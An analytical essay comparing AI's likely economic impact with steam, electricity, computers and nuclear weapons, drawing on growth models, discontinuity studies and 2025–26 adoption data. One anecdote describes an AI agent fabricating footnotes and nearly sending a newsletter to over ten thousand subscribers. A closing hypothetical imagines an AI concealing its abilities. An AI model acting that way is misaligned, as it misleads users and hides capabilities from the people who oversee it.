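The economist Carlota Perez gives finance a much larger role. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), she counts five revolutions, each lasting about half a century. She dates them from Richard Arkwright's cotton mill at Cromford (1771), the *Rocket* steam locomotive (1829), Andrew Carnegie's steelworks (1875), Ford's Model T (1908) and Intel's microprocessor (1971).

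In Perez's account, each revolution starts with an installation period of two or three decades. Investors put money into the new industries and the infrastructure they need, eventually far more than the industries can repay. A crash follows, such as those of 1929 and 2000. The investors lose their money, but the railways or cables remain for others to use. If governments then write suitable rules and institutions adapt, a deployment period begins, in which the technology spreads through the whole economy and many more people benefit.

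This account belongs to an older tradition. In the 1920s, the Russian economist Nikolai Kondratiev studied records of prices, wages, interest rates and output in several countries, going back to the late 18th century, and thought he could see waves lasting about 50 years each. Joseph Schumpeter later attributed the waves to clusters of innovations.

The statistical evidence for regular waves is weak. Kondratiev had data for only about two and a half waves, and he smoothed some of his series with nine-year averages. Eugen Slutsky, who worked at the same institute in Moscow, showed in 1927 that averaging random numbers can produce convincing waves. In 1987, Solomos Solomou examined growth between 1850 and 1973 and rejected the idea of a regular 50-year wave. In 2010, Andrey Korotayev and Sergey Tsirel reported a wave of 52 to 53 years in world output, but their data began in 1870 and so covered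 fewer than three repetitions. Nathan Rosenberg and Claudio Frischtak also pointed out in 1984 that nobody had explained why major innovations should arrive at regular intervals.

Perez avoids some of these objections because she claims that a sequence of events repeats, not that growth rises and falls on schedule. But she has only five cases, and she chose their starting dates long after everyone knew which inventions had mattered.

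Perez's treatment of the 1920s shows how much depends on such choices. David and Wright see that decade as the time when electricity, already an old technology, finally raised productivity, and they treat Ford's assembly line as a subsidiary development. Perez puts electricity in the revolution that began with steel, and sees the 1920s as a speculative boom in the installation phase of the next revolution, which was based on cars and mass production. If economists can place such a well-documented decade in opposite phases, they will find it even harder to place the present. Perez has argued that AI is part of the computing revolution and not the start of a sixth revolution.

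The popular claim that each technology produces economic gains sooner than the last also depends on the choice of dates. Steam had its peak effect about a century after Watt's engine. The electricity surge came about 40 years after Edison's first power station, and the computer surge about 25 years after the microprocessor. But if one counts from the first electronic computers of the 1940s, computers took about 50 years, longer than electricity.

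### Inventing a technology or spreading it

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the biggest gains from general-purpose technologies like these go to countries that spread them through many industries, whoever invented them. He disputes the common view that a country gets ahead by dominating the newest industries. Spreading a technology this way takes many ordinary engineers and technicians who can adapt it to local needs, as well as links between them and researchers at the frontier.

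Ding bases this on three historical cases. In the first industrial revolution, France had excellent scientists, but Britain had more mechanics who could build and maintain iron machinery in many trades. In the late 19th century, Germany led the world in synthetic dyes and much of science, while the United States pulled ahead in productivity by spreading machine tools and standardised parts across its industries. In the 1980s, Japanese companies took the lead in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected Japan's economy to overtake theirs. It never did, which Ding attributes largely to Japan's slower adoption of computers in the rest of its economy. He also compares a larger group of countries and finds that those with better training in software engineering tended to adopt computers more widely.

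Japan is the most persuasive of the three cases, because the common view led to a clear prediction that turned out to be wrong. But Japan also had a property and stock market crash around 1990 and an ageing population, so slow computerisation is not the only possible explanation. The American case depends on which technology one considers decisive. Ding has a good reason for choosing machine tools over electricity, since the United States was already overtaking Britain when electric motors supplied less than 5% of American factory power, but he made that choice knowing which country had won. Britain also complicates the argument, because it adopted electric motors quickly between the wars and gained relatively little. That fits Ding's emphasis on skills better than the idea that the fastest adopter gains the most.

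Ding's argument works best when inventions cross borders more easily than the skills needed to use them. British engineers couldn't keep steam to themselves, and Japanese companies could buy American computers. But a government or company that developed a very capable AI system might be able to keep it private and use it for research straight away. Its lead in invention could then grow before the technology began to spread. Steam engines, electric motors and the computers of the 1980s couldn't do the research that produced their successors, so Ding's cases provide little evidence about what would happen if AI could.

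## Has technology ever changed the world at a single threshold?

Economists study steam, electricity and computers because those technologies spread through whole economies, which takes a long time. Such technologies are a poor sample for judging how often technology causes sudden change, so the research group AI Impacts searched history for sudden advances.

### Jumps measured in years

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly, according to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. The suggestions came from friends and readers, people hoping for a cash bounty, and Google Images searches for graphs with a sudden rise. The researchers then looked for a measure that people might care about and that had enough old data to show a trend.

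AI Impacts measured a jump, or discontinuity, by how many years early the progress came. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new machine now takes it to 800. That is 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump large if it was at least 100 years. It called a jump robust if it judged the earlier trend clear enough to make the new point a real surprise.

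AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020, covers 38 trends. The researchers found 63 events that caused jumps equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, but most of the trends were too patchy for the jumps to mean much. Ten events caused jumps that were large and robust. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each of them.

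| Event | What jumped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure, from 13 to 62.5 metres | Taller pyramids within a century or so, then no new record for almost 4,000 years |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of the largest ship | It lost money for years |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | The cable failed after about a month |
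| Second transatlantic cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | A lasting connection |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height reached by a man-made object, from about 1 mile to 25 | It was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | Regular passenger flights two decades later |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | It became the world's busiest road bridge |
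| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | An arms race |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | Moscow and New York were 24 minutes apart, instead of about 14 hours |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature at which a material conducts without resistance, from about 30 to over 90 kelvin | 125 kelvin by 1988 |

Only a few of these changed the world, and some inventions that did change it aren't in the table. Penicillin caused no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling fast. The printing press caused no clear jump in the number of books, but book production began doubling every 43 years instead of every 104.

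Grace also found that jumps were most common in features that are desirable but aren't a product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship. Trends in these features had 4.6 jumps each on average, compared with 0.7 for other trends. This may be because when people care a lot about a measure, they look hard for improvements and find many small ones.

Transatlantic flight shows how steady progress can cause a jump. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as an ocean liner. Aeroplanes got faster year by year, but this made no difference to the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until one could fly that far. By then, aeroplanes were about four times as fast as the best liners. Anyone who had followed both speed and range could have seen the jump coming. The usefulness of AI could jump in a similar way when a weak link that had limited it,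 as range limited aeroplanes, is fixed.

Progress also tended to be faster after a jump. Fifteen of the trends had a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect further rapid progress.

### The case for a jump around AGI

A separate AI Impacts assessment, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, examines eleven arguments for expecting a large jump. None persuaded the group that a jump was more likely for AGI than for other technologies, but the group considers the question open.

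One argument for a single threshold is that the owner of the first AGI could quickly make a huge number of copies. AI Impacts replies that the same is true of a new music player, yet copying it causes no upheaval because everybody already has a slightly worse one. Copying doesn't create a jump in capability, though it can make an existing one more important.

Another argument for a single threshold is that a small improvement in a brain may bring an enormous gain in ability, since humans do far better than chimpanzees at science and technology though the two species separated fairly recently. But evolution wasn't selecting for scientific ability, and engineers who aimed directly at human abilities would probably build something a little worse first. Humans may also owe much of their success to language, which lets them share what they learn, rather than to individual intelligence.

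A third argument is that the usefulness of AI could jump even if its abilities don't. AI Impacts answers with an imaginary gun that becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets travel faster than 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so the gun's price would rise too and its value for money would hardly change. This reply works only if manufacturers know about the threshold in advance and keep spending until they reach it.

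AI Impacts' reply to the idea of an intelligence explosion now looks weaker. The group said that feedback loops are common and rarely dominate, but that quantitative models pointing to very fast growth could change its mind. Eth and Davidson have since built such a model, though it doesn't settle the question.

AI Impacts also relied on an "extremely low base rate" of jumps in technology. At the time, it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years. After the list grew to 63 events, Grace wrote that jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common. This somewhat weakens several of the group's replies, which depend on jumps being rare.

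Steady progress wouldn't rule out a threshold either. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI* points out that a steady line on a graph doesn't show which level will have important real-world effects.

### What changed in 1945

Over about a thousand years, explosives went from roughly half as powerful as TNT by weight to twice as powerful. Fat Man, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, was about 4,500 times as powerful as its own weight in TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

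The group attributes this jump mainly to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, rather than to the chain reaction. The bomb needed a runaway process, but its great power came from a vast store of energy that nobody had used before. This matters for Yudkowsky's comparison with the Chicago pile, because an AI breakthrough on the scale of the bomb would need a similarly large source of untapped ability.

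The cost of explosive power didn't improve in the same way. In 2014 dollars, an early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 to build for each ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 including the Manhattan Project. TNT itself cost about $10,400 a ton. But Grace (2015) notes in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives* that a nuclear attack needed one plane instead of many, and that planes and crews seem to have cost far more than the bombs they carried. The cost of destroying a city may therefore still have fallen abruptly.

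The bomb was also unusual because people realized so late that they could build one. Only a few years earlier, most physicists had doubted it was possible. According to AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons*, nuclear weapons were probably worth building as soon as scientists discovered them, so there was no earlier period of gradual improvement. AI companies, by contrast, have been selling systems weaker than AGI for years and spending heavily to improve them. A jump like the bomb's seems most plausible if somebody finds a much better method that runs on chips the companies already own.

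In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor call nuclear weapons an "anti-analogy" for AGI. They think the bomb made sense as a milestone because its explosion was unmistakable and its effect was immediate, whereas AGI would have neither property. They blame the comparison for bad predictions and policies, and it has also led to proposals for a Manhattan Project for AGI.

They are right about the first property, judging by the arguments over GPT-6 Astra. But even the atomic bomb was unmistakable only to people who knew about it. After the first test, in New Mexico in July 1945, the army told the press that an ammunition store had exploded. A company could also know for months that its AI had passed an important threshold before anyone outside found out.

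The bomb had an immediate but narrow effect. Japan announced its surrender six days after the attack on Nagasaki, and historians still disagree about how much the Soviet Union's entry into the war contributed. Most of the bomb's effect on relations between states took longer. By the end of the 1946 tests at Bikini Atoll, the United States had four bombs left of the nine it had built. The Soviet Union did not test its first bomb until 1949. In 1945, the fastest way to get a weapon across the Atlantic was a plane flying at 288 knots, and the missile that could do it at about 10,000 knots came 12 years later.

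Military doctrine took just as long to develop. American forces had built nuclear weapons into their plans by 1950, partly because they believed the bombs were cheap for their power. According to a Brookings study quoted by AI Impacts, nobody had ever checked whether this was true. The American services had no unified plan for nuclear war until 1960. The nuclear standoff people now associate with the bomb therefore took about 15 years to develop, and it required a rival's arsenal and a second major advance, in missiles.

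This history supports the single-threshold view better than the delay suggests. After 1945, the arsenals and missiles followed more or less automatically, since governments could solve most of the remaining problems with money and engineers. The fifteen-year delay was also much shorter than electricity's, probably because a few governments could adopt the weapons without waiting for thousands of firms to reorganise. The same physics changed the civilian economy far less. Nuclear power stations began supplying electricity in the 1950s and now produce only about a tenth of the world's supply.

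### Hunting, farming and industry

The best historical evidence for a threshold affecting the whole economy comes from much longer periods. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998, revised 2000) fitted a model to estimates of world output over the past two million years. He found that three modes of growth were enough to describe the estimates. In each mode, output doubles at regular intervals until a faster mode takes over.

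| Mode | When it became the largest part of output | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Growth in world output beyond what earlier modes would have produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | About 2 million BC | 224,000 years | No earlier human mode | About 480-fold |
| Farming | About 4900 BC | 909 years | About 250 times | About 190-fold |
| Industry | About 2020 | 6.3 years | About 140 times | More than 580-fold by 2000 |

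The date for industry looks absurdly late because Hanson's model allows some transitions to be more gradual than others. If *x* is the output of the old mode and *y* that of the new one, total output is (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*). When *a* is 1, this is the sum of the two. When *a* is very large, the total is close to the output of the bigger mode, so the economy switches sharply from one to the other. Hanson estimated *a* at 2.4 for the change to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry. Farmers and hunters competed for the same land, so farming largely replaced hunting. The change to industry was slow because farming and industry helped each other. Better farming freed workers for factories, and factories made tools for farms.

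This model is consistent with both views of AI. It includes several transformations and gives no reason to think that industry is the last mode, which fits the idea of a series. But only a handful of transformations mattered at this scale, and each changed the growth rate itself, which fits the idea of a threshold. Steam, electricity and computers all belong to the industrial mode. AI may only help growth continue at about its present rate, as electricity did, or it may begin a new mode, as farming did.

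Hanson calculated that if a new mode sped up growth by as much as the earlier ones had, the world economy would double every one to two and a half weeks. In his illustration, the growth rate rises by only 6% in the first noticeable year, for example from 4% to 4.24%. Within six years, the economy grows by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

That forecast is very fragile. The doubling time for hunting depends on just two population estimates from before 10,000 BC, and economists estimated most early output from population by assuming that people lived close to subsistence. A participant in *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who had built a model of this kind, wrote that with data this bad, advanced mathematics might add little to informal debate. The forecast also rests on only two transitions between human modes, or three counting the change from the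 growth of animal brains to the growth of human populations.

The model hasn't predicted recent growth well either. Hanson thought that the world economy was doubling about every 15 years and slowly speeding up towards a doubling every 6.3 years. According to *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020), it took from 2000 to 2019 to double. If the industrial doubling time is 19 years, the industrial economy grew only about 48 times as fast as the farming economy. A new mode with a speed-up between 48 and 250 times would then double output every four weeks to five months. That would still be extraordinary, but the forecast depends heavily on the estimate of the industrial doubling time.

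In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor also object that growth during the industrial revolution averaged less than 3% a year and was remarkable because it lasted for decades. Nobody in 1800 could have identified the threshold from the output figures, because steam had barely affected them. But the change was quick by the standards of the farming economy. In a simpler version of his model, Hanson dates the start of faster growth to 1730 and the full industrial mode to 1903. Those 173 years are less than a fifth of the farming economy's doubling time, and a fifth of today's doubling time is about four years. The proportion need not stay the same, but the slowness of the industrial revolution isn't good evidence that the next transition would also take a century or more.

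Growth may not have had separate modes. Roodman fits a single curve in which growth speeds up as the economy gets bigger. If we ignore random shocks and depreciation, the growth rate is *s* × *y*^*B*, where *y* is world output and *s* is a constant. He estimates *B* at 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. The agricultural and industrial revolutions "shrink to gentle undulations" on this curve, so it has neither a threshold nor distinct stages.

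The curve also reaches infinity, with a median projected date of 2047. Roodman doesn't take this literally. He suggests that the world economy may be less stable than the last two centuries imply, and that it could grow much faster or collapse. Actual growth has been steadier than his curve. American output per person has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, which is hard to reconcile with constant acceleration.

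### Two per cent or thirty

Large, robust jumps made up about 14% of all the progress in AI Impacts' trends. An average trend had about a 0.1% chance of one in any year, or about 1% over a decade. But AI advances quickly, and if jumps depend on progress rather than time, 14% is a better starting point for the chance that AI reaches human level during one. Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends they expected to jump. The two AI trends in the study, chess and image recognition, had no jump equal to even ten years of progress.

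Measuring jumps in years also works badly for a field that moves this fast. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a ten-year jump would be a ten-billion-fold gain. A hundredfold gain overnight would count as a jump of only two years, which is too small for AI Impacts to record, but it could easily put one company far ahead of all the others.

The chance of a new growth mode is even less certain. The world has changed mode twice in roughly 10,000 years, which suggests a chance of about 2% per century. But in Hanson's model, output has doubled about 26 times since two million BC, or about 13 times per change. Output now doubles four or five times a century, which suggests a chance of about 30% per century. Both calculations use the same two events, and we can't tell from history which is right.

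Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* draws the suitably modest conclusion that even people who distrust every detailed model should allow some chance of explosive growth, because growth has sped up so much before. I would put more weight on direct evidence about whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration than on either the 2% or the 30% figure.

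## Is AI spreading as earlier technologies did?

Electric motors supplied half of American factory power before manufacturing productivity rose sharply. If AI follows the same path, its abilities should improve first, followed by widespread use and, years later, large economic gains. The first stage is well under way. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), by early 2026 GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic job tasks, but the economic effects remained muted.

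### A quarter of American firms

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and 1.2 billion in September 2026, roughly one in seven people. Personal computers and the internet started more slowly. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that almost 40% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT came out. They put adoption at 20% for both the internet, two years after it opened to commercial traffic, and the personal computer, three years after IBM launched its first. But ChatGPT is free to try for anyone with a phone, while a personal computer cost thousands of dollars.

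Firms have adopted AI more slowly than individuals. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of firms whether they have recently used AI in any business function. The share that said yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 21.8% in late July 2026 and 24.6% in early October, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. It will reach half in late 2029 if it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points a year, or in mid-2028 if it keeps growing at the same percentage rate.

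| Technology | Measure (United States) | About a quarter | About half | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors | Share of factory power | 1909 | 1919 | 10 years |
| Personal computers | Share of households with one | 1993 | 2000 | 7 years |
| Internet | Share of households online | Late 1998 | 2001 | Just under 3 years |
| AI | Share of firms using it | October 2026 | 2028 or 2029, if growth continues | 2 to 3 years |

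AI therefore seems to be spreading through firms about as fast as the internet spread through homes, and much faster than electric motors spread through factories. But the rows measure very different depths of use. A firm can count as an AI user if someone there used a chatbot to draft a letter, whereas a factory with one small motor and a large steam engine added almost nothing to the electric share.

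The Census figure also gives a bakery with three employees the same weight as a bank with 100,000. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but these firms employed 32% of workers. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) reports that among firms with at least 250 employees, the share using AI averaged 40.7% over the six surveys to early October 2026.

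Comparisons with earlier years are risky because the bureau changed its question in November 2025. It had previously asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", which leaves out a lot of office work. About 12% of the largest firms said yes to the old question in September 2025, and about 30% said yes to the new one by February. The change in wording probably explains most of that increase. A widely shared chart based on the old question had seemed to show large firms abandoning AI.

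The survey question changed again in October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". In the next survey, the share of firms that didn't know whether they used AI rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, and the share saying yes fell to 24.2%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. The share saying yes was back up to 25.0% two weeks later, so the drop probably means very little.

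Firms have been fairly good at predicting their own adoption. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that in early 2025 about 9% of firms planned to be using AI within six months, and about that share were using it by the end of June. Around the end of 2025, 22% expected to be using it within six months, and by July nearly that share were.

### More code, but not many more products

If AI is having large economic effects anywhere, they should be visible in software. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise AI-written code. They estimated in *Who is using AI to code?* that AI writes 29% of functions, the small building blocks of a program, in American code written in Python.

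*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who started using AI tools with similar developers who hadn't, and counted their commits (saved changes to a program). Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the gain to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

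The gains were smaller at later stages. The number of projects rose by only 50% and the number of releases by 30%. Across four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

They attribute the gap to weak links in the human part of the work, and estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25. This number measures how easily one input can replace another, with zero meaning that the two are needed in fixed proportions. In the standard formula with that elasticity, output is

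(*a* × *C*^−3 + (1 − *a*) × *H*^−3)^(−1/3)

where *C* is coding, *H* is the human work around it, both start at 1, and *a* is the weight on coding. A weight of 0.57 reproduces the main result, since raising *C* to 2.8 (a gain of 180%) then raises output by 30%. With the same weight, unlimited free coding would raise output by only 33%. The weight is chosen to fit and the real process is messier, but if this is roughly right, better coding tools have almost nothing left to add until something else in the process changes.

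There are milder explanations. Software may be released months after its code is written, so some of the effect may not have appeared yet. Agents may also save their work more often than people do, which would inflate the number of commits. Total app use is a harsh test, because people have limited time to spend on their phones, however good the apps become.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study by He and colleagues, followed 802 developers at a company that had publicly told them to double their output. It counted pull requests, which are batches of changes submitted for review. He and colleagues checked whether developers were splitting the same work into smaller requests, but the number of files in each request stayed the same, and the number of changed lines grew faster than the number of requests. Output rose only about 9% when the company announced the target. The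 main gain began when each developer started using AI, and output doubled after about nine months.

Some of the gain came from longer hours. Developers went from 14.1 active days a month to 15.2, and the share of activity outside working hours rose from 7% to 11%. Bug fixes also grew faster than new features, and He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the bugs were old or introduced by AI. Still, nine months is a very short lag by historical standards, at least for individual programmers who already had the tools.

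### Why profits have barely moved

McKinsey, a consulting firm that sells advice on adopting AI, surveys companies about the technology every year. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. Eight in ten respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37% credited it with any effect on their organisation's profit before interest and tax, about the same as the year before.

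The eight in ten may be misjudging how AI affects their own work. Sarma and colleagues cite a randomised trial by METR in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, though they believed it had made them 20% faster. The trial used early-2025 tools, and more recent coding studies suggest that the effect has since reversed. Even so, the trial is a good reason to distrust anyone's estimate of how much time AI saves them.

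Flat profits are also weak evidence that productivity is flat. If every firm in an industry uses AI to cut its costs by 5%, competition may force them all to cut prices, passing the gain to customers. Other gains are used up inside the firm. Τα Νέα's *CEOs* (2026) reported in November that, in a survey of 1,200 chief executives by the consultants EY-Parthenon, 23% said other existing needs absorbed the benefits of AI before they reached the accounts. Only 16% had a clear, up-to-date picture of the return on their investment.

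A simpler explanation, suggested by a larger survey, is that most people don't use AI much. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of their firms used AI, far above the Census figure, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. If AI doubled what someone got done in those 90 minutes, their output over a 45-hour week would rise by about 3%.

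The same executives expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over the next three years, or just under half a percentage point a year. That is not far below Crafts's average for electricity between 1899 and 1929, although the measures differ. Managers may be worse at predicting the effects of AI than whether they will use it. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, the share who expected AI to shrink their workforce was about twice the share who reported a year later that it had.

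None of this shows that AI is doing worse than earlier technologies. ChatGPT is four years old. Four years after Edison opened his Manhattan power station, hardly any factory had an electric motor, and four years after the IBM PC, Solow had not yet remarked that the computer age was missing from the productivity statistics. Sustained American productivity growth from computers came about a decade after his remark. A similar lag for AI would last until the mid-2030s.

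### Young workers in exposed jobs

Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford have found the most worrying sign of an effect on jobs. They use records from ADP, which handles payroll for millions of American workers. In 2025, they reported that since late 2022, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen 13% relative to other work. In August 2026 they updated the gap to 19%, though they found no widespread displacement of workers.

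Critics point out that ChatGPT came out in late 2022, just as interest rates were rising and technology companies were ending a hiring boom, so young programmers would have had trouble finding work anyway. The Stanford group tried to rule this out by comparing workers within the same firm, reasoning that a general hiring freeze should affect receptionists as well as programmers. This helps, but a technology company that has hired too many programmers will cut programmers first even without AI. But interest rates alone don't easily explain why the gap kept growing for years afterwards.

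Broader measures show much smaller effects. The Budget Lab at Yale found in 2025 that the mix of occupations in the American workforce had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than in the early years of the internet, and that the change had started before ChatGPT. A Danish study that Sarma and colleagues cite found minimal effects on the labour market up to early 2024. Among alumni of a Goldman Sachs programme for small businesses, 84% of owners who used AI reported no change in their workforce, 6% had cut jobs and 5% had added them, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). These alumni are not typical of small-business owners.

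These findings can all be true at once. Workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed jobs are a small share of the workforce, so even a severe problem for them would barely change national figures. A firm can also stop hiring beginners long before it reorganises the work of experienced staff.

### Could the lag be shorter this time?

AI arrives over networks that already exist, and it improves without users replacing anything. A firm that subscribed to a chatbot in 2024 had a much better one by 2026, whereas a factory that bought a motor in 1900 still had the same motor in 1910. This helps explain why use of AI has grown so fast. Its economic effects may come more slowly, since factories with electric power still took years to remove the shafts that had driven their machines.

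Unlike motors, which couldn't redesign factories, AI can do some of its own complementary innovation. A bank in the 1970s had to wait for somebody to write banking software, but almost a third of McKinsey's respondents said their organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools. However, AI produces programs more easily than other complements. It can't yet do much to speed up a retraining course or a negotiation with a union, and even within software, releases rose far less than coding did.

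The third reason is that AI companies are among the first and heaviest users of AI, so improvements reach them almost at once. General Electric also adopted its own technology early, filling its works with electric motors in the 1890s, while other manufacturers took decades to catch up. But unlike motors, AI can help with the research that improves it. If this feedback becomes strong enough, slow adoption elsewhere won't hold back AI's capabilities, though it could still delay their benefits.

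Sarma and colleagues warn that AI need not repeat electricity's long lags, but it would be equally unsafe to assume short ones. The evidence so far suggests that the delay between AI gaining a capability and people using it has shrunk a great deal. It is too early to know whether the delay between use and effect has also shrunk.

### What still takes time

Many firms have fitted AI into their old routines. IO+'s *AI is reshaping work, but businesses are slow to adapt* (2026) describes a Deloitte survey of 3,500 business leaders, of whom 81% said that AI had sped up decisions and their execution, but only 25% were using it to transform their operations. At some organisations, employees finish their work faster and then send it through the same approval procedures as before, much as the Taftville mill installed an electric motor but kept its shafts. McKinsey found that the 6% of respondents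 whose organisations gained most from AI were distinguished by having fundamentally redesigned how work was done. This doesn't prove that the redesign caused the gains, because well-run firms may be better at everything.

People also have to check what AI produces. Suppose a program takes six hours to write and two to review. If AI writes it in a few minutes, but the review takes four hours because nobody on the team wrote the code, the whole job still takes about half as long as before. Writing the code even faster would save only minutes. Better checking tools can shorten the review, and a second AI may be able to do part of it, so verification is a more promising target for automation than reorganisation.

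Users can't easily skip checking AI's work because it is hard to tell when a task is beyond its abilities. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment at Boston Consulting Group in which consultants with GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within its abilities, but did substantially worse on tasks outside them.

Reliability matters most when an agent works through many steps alone. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it completes a hundred-step task only about 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it succeeds about 90% of the time. A modest technical improvement could therefore quickly turn an agent that nobody trusts into one that many people use.

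In early 2026, a researcher at Epoch AI asked AI agents to copy one of his articles from a document to a newsletter site, a tedious task that takes him about two hours. One agent copied the text but made up the footnotes, and at one point it had the cursor over the button that would have sent the result to more than ten thousand subscribers. Newer agents are probably better at this, but people who have seen an agent make such mistakes are likely to keep supervising them.

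Someone also has to be responsible when AI makes a mistake. In Deloitte's survey, 40% of organisations let AI act without human approval to some or a moderate extent, while 23% said it was unclear who was responsible when an AI system caused a bad outcome. A hospital may be sued over the kind of error for which a newsletter writer could just apologise. Courts and insurers need time to see real cases, and more capable AI won't necessarily speed them up. This delay is likely to be longest in medicine, law and transport, and very short in marketing.

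### Observations that would favour each picture

The slow version of the staged view predicts this combination of high use and small economic effects. Supporters of the fast version or of a single threshold can reply that today's AI isn't yet good enough to have large effects. Sarma and colleagues think this disagreement may be hard to settle gradually, because evidence about present systems may reveal little about far more capable ones.

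It would help to measure whether the lag is getting shorter. The developers in He's study needed about nine months to double their output. If people who start with later models need three months, and accountants and engineers then show the same pattern, the fast version becomes more likely. If much better models raise coding output fivefold while releases still rise by only 30%, or if firms keep needing years of reorganisation before seeing a gain, the slow version looks right.

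Makrehchi proposes a similar test for society as a whole. If labour markets, education and law adapt within years, AI is continuing the pattern of earlier technologies, whereas a rupture would overwhelm them within months. An employment gap that opened among young programmers, then older ones, and later accountants would suggest a series of transformations, while one that opened in nearly every kind of office work within the same year would fit a single threshold much better.

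Surveys of ordinary firms would give little warning of such a threshold. On the single-threshold view, the first sign would be AI companies making discoveries at a rapidly increasing rate while adoption elsewhere continued at its usual pace. Investigators would need those companies' research records to detect this, because the Census Bureau's survey question covers only whether a firm has used AI in the last two weeks.

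## Which transformations would come first, and does the order matter?

Forecasters usually ask when AGI will arrive and pay much less attention to what else AI will have changed by then, which the research group Forethought considers a serious oversight. Its paper *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) lists 18 ways AI might transform the world, including faster medical research, mass unemployment and more centralised control of armies. The order matters because early changes affect who holds power, what tools people have and what they think of AI, and so how well they cope with later changes.

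### Three worlds in which AGI might arrive

Forethought illustrates this with three hypothetical paths. In one, a silent intelligence explosion, AI has modest effects until a breakthrough sets off rapid self-improvement. AGI then arrives in a world much like today's, where parliaments, courts and agencies have little experience with powerful AI.

In a turbocharged economy, AI first takes on increasingly large tasks in many industries, and research of all kinds speeds up but still needs people. By the time AGI arrives, society has learned by trial and error to handle AI agents about as capable as humans. AI is also a much bigger political issue. Many people have lost their jobs, a few have become extremely rich, and governments may be struggling to keep up with industry.

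On the third path, AI first changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. It works in the background, as a search engine does. When AGI arrives, people who use the right systems understand their situation far better than anyone can today, and very large groups may be able to reach agreements that are now impractical. But if the systems are bad, they could mislead everyone who relies on them.

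Suppose a company discovers that its best AI has been concealing its abilities. In the silent scenario, only a few dozen people know, and the officials they call have never dealt with anything like it. In the turbocharged economy, there are laws and inspectors for AI agents, but the company may be more powerful than the government. On the third path, anyone can ask a trusted AI to assess the evidence, which would help a lot if that AI isn't concealing something too.

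In Forethought's view, people who prepare only for AGI are betting on something close to the silent path. Forethought doubts that path partly because existing AI looks close to what some large transformations require, and partly because technologies rarely advance in big jumps. But the rarity of jumps isn't much evidence against the silent path, because AI research accelerates dramatically without any jump in Eth and Davidson's model.

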